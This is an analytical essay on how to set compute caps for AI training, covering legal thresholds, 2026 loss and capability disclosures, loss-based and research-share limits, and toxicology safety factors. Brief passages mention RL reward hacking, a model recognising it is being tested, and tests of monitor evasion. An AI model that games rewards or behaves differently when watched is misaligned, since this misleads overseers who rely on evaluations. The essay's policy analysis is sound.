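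Another two-tier design uses compute only as the trigger for scrutiny and bases the ban on evidence about the particular model. The European Union already has a version of this: a model that crosses 10^25 gets extra scrutiny, and the AI Office can order a dangerous one off the market. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let the American government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. This design blocks far fewer harmless models than a compute ban, and it is closest to what Heim and Koessler recommend. But it depends entirely on q, because there is no other safeguard if tests miss the danger or find it too late.

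### Whether the legal numbers are evidence for a cap

Three states, a federal order and a federal draft have all used 10^26, but these choices were not independent judgments, so their agreement is not independent evidence of where danger begins. New York amended its law to match California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53, and the federal draft closely follows all three state laws.

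The number also makes little sense as an estimate of danger. On the illustrative curve, the hazard at 10^26 is about 0.285. If legislators had set the trigger there by weighing testing against catastrophe as in the example, with tests that catch half, they must have considered a catastrophe only seven times as costly as testing one order of magnitude of models, or accepted the example's costs and expected danger at around 10^30.7. They were much more likely trying to cover a handful of rich companies, as California's legislators said they were.

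California's rules for updating its threshold would also work poorly for a cap. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year so that the definition keeps applying to models at the frontier. The threshold may therefore need to rise as developers train larger models, whereas a cap would have to fall as methods improved. The department can only advise legislators. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments removed this power, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A cap that only legislators could change would stay too high until they acted.

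The European law lets the Commission adjust its compute threshold without new legislation, in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies train models with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Whoever sets a cap should ignore chip prices when estimating the danger point, and consider them only when estimating how many developers the inspectors would have to watch.

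The laws are more useful for the evidence they can produce than for their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to learn about risks before deciding on stricter policies. Test results and incident reports from models of known size could narrow the estimate of the danger point, which the earlier calculation found more valuable than settling most disputes about V/b. California's threshold of 10^26 limits what the state can learn, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. The state will also publish incident reports only as anonymized totals, so outsiders won't be able to match an incident to the training compute of the model that caused it.

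## The frontier models of 2026 and the loose tie between compute and capability

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic therefore advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a fifth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 the year before.

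Kaplan went further in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, saying that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing else slowed its research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need so much of it for experiments. A cap on the size of each run doesn't limit how many experiments a company can run.

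### What a cap of 10^26 would have stopped

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 but allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4's compute, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and OpenAI soon retired it.

Anthropic has not said which models were the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that they were Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's two most capable lines, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov suggests that training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable model and will take about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model Anthropic has postponed training until January 2027. If those guesses are right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have blocked the first Fable model and would block the postponed one, which would need about 15 times the limit.

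Nesov estimates that methods new in 2026 get about three times as much out of the same compute, so 10^26 FLOP would now be enough to match the first Fable. If so, the cap would have delayed a model of that ability only briefly, until those methods arrived.

The LessWrong discussion was mostly about treaties. backslashN worried about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. Plan A would make new training methods public, on the assumption that this is safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than expected under the plan. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which the disclosure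 does not reveal.

At the speed Meta got from its H100 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 800, so it would be easier to hide. The disclosure is therefore a bigger problem for a plan that publishes methods than for MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research and sets its ceiling 100 times lower. It also gives MIRI a better argument for a low ceiling than the comparison with driving in fog.

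### Where the slack comes from

The same amount of compute can produce models of very different ability, in large part because methods and data differ. Kaplan thinks better methods and data have driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, and *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. Developers usually keep their methods secret, so an inspector who knows a run's size may not know how capable the resulting model is.

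Reinforcement learning can raise a model's ability while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The figures below are from 机器之心's account. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
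|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3. The two models have almost equal losses, but their scores are 22 points apart, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

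One can roughly convert those 22 points into compute. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, those 10 points required a tenfold increase, and at that rate 22 points would require a factor of 10^2.2, or about 160. This estimate is crude, since GPT-4.5 was also the newer model and may have benefited from better methods. But OpenAI cannot have used anything like that much compute on o3, because 160 times GPT-4's compute is more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times the largest known run. A cap that counts reinforcement learning in the total, as the European and Californian methods do, would still have missed most of this jump.

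Distillation lets a developer benefit from a larger training run without repeating it. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned this way from the larger Mythos 5. Distillation creates more slack under a compute cap if the larger model's training isn't counted toward the smaller model's total. Aguirre counts it, but the European Commission does not.

The rest of the looseness between training compute and capability comes from computation at the time of use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran frontier models with far larger computing budgets than standard tests allow. *More compute, more capability* reports that this changed the models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. A model that looks harmless on a small budget may be harmful when someone pays for a large one. No limit on training addresses this, but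 Aguirre's proposed limit on how fast anyone may run a model would.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold yearly improvement often cited in this debate is an older estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 test results for language models built between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula relating each model's loss to its size, data and year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year.

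*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and others in December 2025, found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, twice that figure. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so models from different periods rarely have scores on the same ones. Ho's team therefore used whatever scores existed to estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, on a single scale, so that they could compare how much compute developers needed for the same ability at different dates.

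Estimates for catching up with the frontier are higher still. Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argued in a LessWrong post the same month that the rate might be 60-fold a year. He looked at how little compute later developers needed to match a score someone else had already reached.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The 2024 study used loss, which doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. By that measure, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, whereas a measure based on test scores includes the whole gain.

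Followers also have advantages that pioneers lack. They can train on a stronger model's outputs, copy leaked or published methods, and focus on the tests people will use to judge them. Focusing on those tests inflates the estimate, because a small model may match a large one on popular tests but fall behind on other work.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Researchers would therefore call the design minor or a breakthrough depending on whether they tested it on small models or frontier ones.

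The guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress gives a rough check on estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The figures in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective imply that training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. For algorithms to account for 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, they would have to improve 6.7-fold a year, which is close to the December 2025 estimate. An 80% share would require a 160-fold improvement each year. A threefold improvement would make the share only 46%, so if algorithms now account for most of the progress, the old threefold estimate is too low.

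Which rate an authority should use depends on where it sets the cap. Under MIRI's ceiling, developers could still learn from the larger models already in use, so the catching-up rate applies, except to the extent that the treaty's restrictions on research and distillation hold. At 60-fold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts little more than a year, compared with about four years at threefold. If the cap were set at the size of the largest existing run, developers would have no stronger model to imitate, so the slower rates fit better. Davidson's point favors a low cap somewhat, because methods that help only in very large runs are of little use to developers who aren't allowed to do them.

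### The loss data from OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders made most of these estimates, because companies rarely publish how efficient their training is. That began to change on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are log-perplexities, which are average losses per token. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's log-perplexity of 0.904 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 tokens, and the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1.

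OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out data from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. METR fitted two straight lines to loss by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

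There are several explanations for this striking change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it came mostly from OpenAI fixing its own failure to scale up pretraining, which had lasted about two years while its research on better methods continued. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, so two years of improvements arrived together, and several larger runs followed within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how flat the earlier part of the curve is, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

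Anthropic's figures support gw's explanation. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. It was 0.250 by April 2026, and Anthropic's best internal model reached 0.225 in November, a rate of about 0.043 a year. This is a little over twice the early rate, but comparing an internal model with released ones overstates the recent trend. Pretraining progress probably did speed up across the industry, but much of OpenAI's sevenfold change looks like recovery from a slow period.

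Test scores moved differently from loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was hardly moving then. When loss began falling quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up to match. METR has since suggested that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

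Neither company published each model's training compute alongside its loss, which seriously limits the loss curves' usefulness for setting a compute cap. Loss falls when a developer uses better methods or more compute, and the curves don't separate the two effects. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore does not mean that the danger point is falling seven times as fast. If the companies added compute figures for even a few of these models, outsiders could estimate the rate of progress directly.

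### Limiting loss instead of run size

Under Pachocki's common limits, developers would promise not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki admits not knowing what they would be. OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November. At the pace METR measured since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older pace, it would take one and a half to two and a half years.

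Such a limit is appealing because, unlike a compute cap, it does not loosen as pretraining methods improve. A developer that doubles its pretraining efficiency reaches the limit with half the compute. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, and loss keeps falling after models have mastered most tests. But an inspector cannot work out a model's loss by counting the chips in a building. Verifying compliance would require access to the model and to test data that the developer had not trained on.

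Loss per token isn't directly comparable between companies that split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100 units. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second model looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a limit that ignored this difference would constrain Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference.

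Kaplan's more fundamental objection is that, because of reinforcement learning, a limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher (149 versus 137).

A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, and recover the lost ability later. Customers never see pretraining loss, so they wouldn't pay less for the finished model. Kaplan thinks a score on many tests is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

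*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would catch that trick, but some changes to training also have honest purposes, so it may be unclear whether they count as cheating. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives.

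Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a higher score by improper means. Kaplan compared four recent models that had received the same training after pretraining. In automated audits for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, the models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest. The results suggest that stronger pretrained models learn the intended behavior more reliably. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could explain part of its good score.

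OpenAI has reason to worry about pretraining in particular because, as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, so it is uncertain whether a loss limit would lower the risk from the models it allowed.

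Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, support the proposal anyway. They think further training may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. Companies would also keep discovering better methods that they could not yet use. Larsen and colleagues still expect the limit to slow development, and they would rather start with a flawed standard and improve it. That is reasonable for a voluntary agreement between companies that want it to work, but a law that companies were trying to evade would need a measure that is harder to manipulate.

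Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index applied after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check these measures.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

The AI Futures Project's preferred approach limits the share of its compute that a company may spend on improving AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent disaster, and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

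On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say a company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would then check the figures. Dean and Larsen believe extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying to cheat. In their example of a company without a cap, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research.

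The hardest part is sorting jobs into capabilities and safety work, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. But they prefer a definition that doesn't cover everything an AI company does, so that companies can put the remaining compute into safety research and outside access.

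Lifland and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting minimums instead. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from its safety research, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge whether the work was really about safety. The publication requirement would also discourage companies from passing off valuable research as safety work.

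Some companies may agree to disclose how they allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures the public could follow, alongside AI's share of research and the oversight of AI agents. Publishing the allocation does not commit Anthropic to limiting it.

A cap on the share of compute used for research needs no estimate of the danger point. This is its main attraction but also its weakness, because it slows progress toward dangerous models without stopping anyone from reaching them. The amount of research it allows also grows as companies buy more chips. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of about 4.3, but a company whose total compute doubled every year would return to its old level of research compute in a little over two years. The authority would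 have to lower the share as companies grew, or limit the amount of research compute directly.

Used alongside a cap on run size, though, it addresses the weakness that Anthropic's disclosure revealed. A cap on run size becomes less effective as research lets developers get more capability from each operation, and that research takes compute. An authority that restricted both run size and research compute would slow the fall in the danger point and could wait longer before lowering its cap.

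### How precise a compute cap can be

Even if an authority knew exactly how much compute one leading developer would need today to train a dangerous model, it could not set an equally exact cap. Two years of better methods would lower the danger point by a factor of 9 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 36 if it improved sixfold. Tools and fine-tuning added later might improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would. Another kind of training might do for some future model what reinforcement learning did for o3. The 30% counting error that the European Commission accepts hardly matters by comparison.

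An authority can allow for expected progress by starting with a lower cap, but it can't know how large that progress will be. The estimates for methods and for tools each span a factor of four, and catching-up rates and new kinds of training could add much more uncertainty. It seems fair to treat the combined uncertainty as an error with a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude.

Adding that error to the illustrative curve widens its standard deviation from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1.8. For someone who considers a catastrophe 100 times as bad as losing an order of magnitude of compute, the best ceiling then falls from 10^23.2 to 10^22.5 FLOP, a factor of four to five. This reduction is in addition to any allowance for expected progress.

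So a compute cap can be right to within about a factor of ten. The difference between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 is not worth negotiators' time, but the choice between 10^24 and 10^27 still matters. The 2026 evidence shows that even under a cap of 10^27, a developer can advance the frontier with a tenth of the permitted compute. A cap also becomes less precise as it ages. After ten years, the difference between threefold and sixfold annual progress alone amounts to a factor of about 1,000, as wide as the whole range of proposed caps.

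## Limits on food additives and chemicals: dividing by a safety factor

Food regulators also have to set limits without knowing exactly where harm to people begins. They find a dose that causes no visible harm in animals and divide it by 100. This is a definite rule for the size of a safety margin, which the compute proposals lack. Toxicologists have had about seventy years to find out how well it works.

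### How an additive gets its limit

Regulators call the limit an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk, given what is known at the time. To find it, toxicologists feed groups of animals different doses, often for two years, and compare them with animals that received none. The highest dose with no observed harmful effect is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or no-effect dose. Toxicologists divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others.

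The sweetener acesulfame K, which people consume mostly in flavored drinks, is a simple example. Rats ate a diet containing 3% acesulfame K for two years, or about 1,500 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, and showed no ill effects. Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2025), in *Re‐evaluation of acesulfame K (E 950) as food additive*, used this study to set a new European limit:

1,500 ÷ (10 × 10) = 15 milligrams per kilogram per day

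For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, that is about a gram a day.

The old European limit was 9 milligrams per kilogram, from a study in which dogs ate 900 milligrams per kilogram without harm. An international committee had switched from the dog study to the rat study in 1991, partly because two years is a larger share of a rat's life than of a dog's. European regulators kept using the dog study because the sweetener reached much higher concentrations in the dogs' blood. In both studies the no-effect dose was the highest dose tested, so neither showed where harm begins. The limit rose by two thirds because regulators relied on a different study. A compute cap based on the largest safe training run has the same weakness, since it depends on how large a run developers happen to have tried.

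### Where the 100 came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace its history and call the number arbitrary. The factor was originally also meant to allow for additives doing more harm together than separately. An international committee adopted it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". Toxicologists did not settle on the present explanation, two factors of ten multiplied together, until the 1970s and early 1980s, and they no longer included the effects of mixtures.

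Later refinements kept the overall safety factor at 100. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten into two parts, one for how the body processes a chemical and one for how its tissues respond. He chose values that preserved the total so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

Since 1996, American law has by default required an additional tenfold safety factor for pesticides to protect infants and children, which brings the usual total to 1,000. According to *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may use a different factor only if reliable data show that it would be safe for infants and children.

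### Benchmark doses

The no-effect dose depends on the size of the study. Suppose a dose harms one animal in ten. If researchers give it to 10 animals, they have a 35% chance of seeing no harm. With 50 animals, the chance is about 0.5%. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher no-effect doses and looser limits, which rewards companies for doing poor research.

A no-effect dose may still have an effect. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimated effect at this dose averages close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal has a tumor, and about 5% for measurements such as body weight.

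The benchmark-dose method corrects for study size, so that weaker evidence leads to a stricter limit. Toxicologists choose a small but meaningful effect, such as harm to an extra 10% of animals. They fit several curves to the results from all the doses, average the curves, and estimate the dose that would cause the chosen effect. They base the limit on the low end of the uncertainty range, which the true dose has about a 95% chance of exceeding. If a large study and a small one both gave an estimate of 100 milligrams, the low end might be 80 for the large study and 30 for the small one.

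The sweetener sucralose shows how much the choice of method and factor can matter. Its European limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram came from dividing a no-effect dose of 1,500 by the standard factor of 100. Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2026), in *Re‐evaluation of sucralose (E 955) as a food additive*, looked again at rats that had lost weight on sucralose and decided that the taste of the food could not fully explain the loss. Their benchmark dose was only 55. Dividing it by 100 would have cut the limit to 0.55, but they had enough data on sucralose itself to use a much smaller factor. They kept the limit at 15, which implies a factor of at most about 3.7. *The dietary sweetener sucralose is a negative modulator of T cell-mediated responses* gives the American limit as 5, so regulators still differ threefold on one of the most thoroughly studied additives.

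### Whether ten times ten is enough

Later data suggest that a factor of 100 is more than enough for most chemicals but too little for a sizable minority. Small animals generally clear chemicals from their bodies faster, so part of the first factor of ten is needed just to correct for body size. Martin and colleagues give a typical adjustment of 4 for rats and 7 for mice, which leaves a factor of only 2.5 or 1.4 for all other differences between the animals and people. For 37% of the 61 cancer drugs in one comparison, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. These patients were very ill, so the comparison probably overstates how sensitive people are.

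Estimates also differ on whether a factor of ten is enough to cover differences between people. By one estimate, it leaves only 162 healthy adults in a million unprotected. But *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* (Varshavsky et al., 2023) cites a World Health Organization analysis that supports a factor of 14 to protect all but the most sensitive 5% of people, and 42 to protect all but 1%. Those figures come mainly from healthy adults, so they may be too low for newborns or people with certain diseases.

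Abdo and colleagues (2015), in *Population-Based in Vitro Hazard and Concentration–Response Assessment of Chemicals*, tested 179 chemicals on 1,086 human cell lines. For about half the chemicals, the most sensitive 1% of cell lines reacted at concentrations within a factor of three of the median cell line's. The standard method allows for about that much difference in tissue response. For some chemicals, the difference was more than tenfold.

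Estimates of the share of chemicals for which the full factor of 100 is too small range from under 5% to nearly 40%. Martin and colleagues calculate 15 to 20% for limits based on rat studies. They conclude that regulators meant 100 to be adequate, never to cover the worst case.

### Safety factors for a compute cap

An authority could set a compute cap in the same way. It would take the largest training run that has done no visible harm and divide its compute by a factor for each reason the next run of that size might be more dangerous. These factors could account for abilities that testers missed, improvements from better tools and fine-tuning after the tests, and better training methods developed before the authority next reviews the cap.

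The table gives a middle value and a bad case for each. The figures for missed abilities are invented. The figures for later improvements use Heim and Koessler's range of 5 to 20. The figures for better methods assume sixfold or tenfold progress a year, with two years between reviews.

| Reason for the factor | Middle value | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that testers missed | 3 | 10 |
| Improvements after the tests | 10 | 20 |
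| Two years of better methods | 36 | 100 |
| All three multiplied | 1,080 | 20,000 |

If the largest safe run used 10^26 FLOP, combining the bad cases gives a ceiling of 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than half the compute OpenAI used to train a small version of GPT-3, and 16 H100s at full speed could reach it in under four days. The ceiling comes from combining three cautious assumptions that each seem reasonable separately, not from anyone's judgment about a sensible limit on AI.

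The three bad cases are unlikely to happen together. If each has a one-in-twenty chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. For chemicals, Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, replace the fixed factors with probability distributions and combine those. One can do roughly the same here by working in orders of magnitude. The middle values add up to 3.03. The bad cases lie 0.52, 0.30 and 0.44 above them, and for independent bell curves these gaps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

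3.03 + √(0.52² + 0.30² + 0.44²) ≈ 3.78

The total factor is about 6,000, with a one-in-twenty chance of being too small. The ceiling rises from 5 × 10^21 to about 1.7 × 10^22 but is still very low, because most of the total comes from the middle values. The method also makes the factor too small if the bad cases tend to occur together, for example because one discovery improves both training and the tools people use afterward.

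Better information and more frequent reviews help more. Developers already build many tools into a model before they test it, so a factor of 2 for later improvements might be enough. If the authority also reviewed the cap every six months, it would need a factor of 2.4 for better methods instead of 36. With a factor of 3 for missed abilities, the middle total falls from 1,080 to about 15, and the first ceiling rises from about 10^23 to nearly 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

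Toxicologists have also had to limit the size of the combined safety factor. The EPA recognizes five kinds of uncertainty and usually assigns each a factor of 3 or 10. Multiplying five factors of 10 would give 100,000, but according to FEMA, the American emergency management agency, the combined factor ranges from 10 to 3,000.

The authority could also use the benchmark-dose approach, estimating the danger point and starting from the low end of the range rather than from a run in which nobody noticed harm. On the illustrative curve, with its best guess of 10^27 FLOP, there is a 95% chance that the danger point is above 10^24.5 FLOP. If research halved the standard deviation, that level would rise to 10^25.8 FLOP. This would give developers who wanted a higher cap a reason to publish better evidence, whereas a cap based on the largest run without visible harm gives them a reason not to look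 hard for harm.

A fixed safety factor is applied without considering how much of a burden the limit will be. Chiu and Slob make this criticism of chemical limits, and add that the usual method works best when people's exposure is already far below the limit. Most people who consume acesulfame K are far below its limit, so a large safety factor is little burden to them. A compute cap with the same factor would stop training runs that companies want to do.

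The earlier rule for setting a cap does account for the loss from forgone compute. Dividing the best guess for the danger point by 100 gives a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Under the illustrative curve, that cap is right if a catastrophe is about 8 times as bad as losing an order of magnitude of compute. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad, the right factor is about 6,000, or about 130 if the uncertainty is also halved. A factor of 100 could therefore be sensible for a compute cap, but only for some combinations of losses and uncertainty.

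### How long a margin lasts

If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of g each year, a margin lasts for

years = log(margin) ÷ log(g)

| Margin | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (one order of magnitude) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times (two orders) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 times (three orders) | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

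Each tenfold increase in the safety margin adds the same number of years before the cap must be lowered. If progress is sixfold a year, an authority that wants to keep the same cap for a decade would have to set it about 60 million times below the danger point.

The protection also weakens well before the margin is used up. On the illustrative curve, a cap of 10^25 FLOP starts with a hundredfold margin and a 9% chance of being too high. With sixfold progress a year, that chance rises to 25% after 1.3 years and 50% after 2.6 years.

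### How fast the cap has to fall

To keep its margin, a cap has to fall as fast as the danger point. A danger point that starts at D and falls by a factor of g each year is D / g^t after t years. A cap that starts at C and falls at the same rate is C / g^t, so the ratio between them stays at D / C. With threefold annual progress, the authority has to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year, and with sixfold progress, to a sixth.

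| Yearly progress | Cap at the start (FLOP) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 10^20 |

In practice an authority would lower the cap in steps. The margin is then smallest just before each review, so to keep a margin of at least M with T years between reviews, the authority has to set the cap at

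D / (M × g^T)

If progress is sixfold each year, a cap reviewed yearly needs an extra safety factor of 6, and a cap reviewed every two years needs an extra factor of 36. An authority that can act quickly can therefore start with a higher cap.

Setting a schedule also requires an estimate of g, but a schedule based on the wrong rate is still much better than a fixed cap. If the cap falls threefold a year while methods improve sixfold, the margin halves each year. A hundredfold margin then lasts 6.6 years, compared with 2.6 years under a fixed cap.

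The treaty or law could contain the schedule from the start, with the cap falling each year unless evidence showed that progress had slowed. As with the children's factor for pesticides, the burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted the looser limit. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft would also be less of a problem, because they could block a suspension of the cuts but not the cuts themselves.

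A falling cap gives up more benefits than a fixed one. If it falls as fast as methods improve, new models stay at about the same level of ability, and the public loses the improvements a fixed cap would have allowed.

The cap also eventually becomes too low to enforce. Starting at 10^25 FLOP, it would fall to 10^22 in 6.3 years with threefold progress a year, 3.9 years with sixfold and 3.0 years with tenfold. A cluster too small for inspectors to find reliably could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A schedule can therefore maintain a margin for several years, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think safety research may need. To maintain it that long, governments would also have to restrict research, as MIRI's draft does.

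### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Toxicologists can raise the dose until animals become ill, and repeat the experiment with as many animals as they can afford, without endangering people. No responsible developer would train past the danger point to find out where it is, and if a model did cause a catastrophe, it might be impossible to repeat the experiment, so researchers can only extrapolate from weaker models.

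A toxic dose also does not change over time. Castle and colleagues could base a limit in 2025 on a rat study that regulators had used in 1991, because the same amount of acesulfame K has the same effect on a rat today. But evidence from a training run goes out of date as methods improve.

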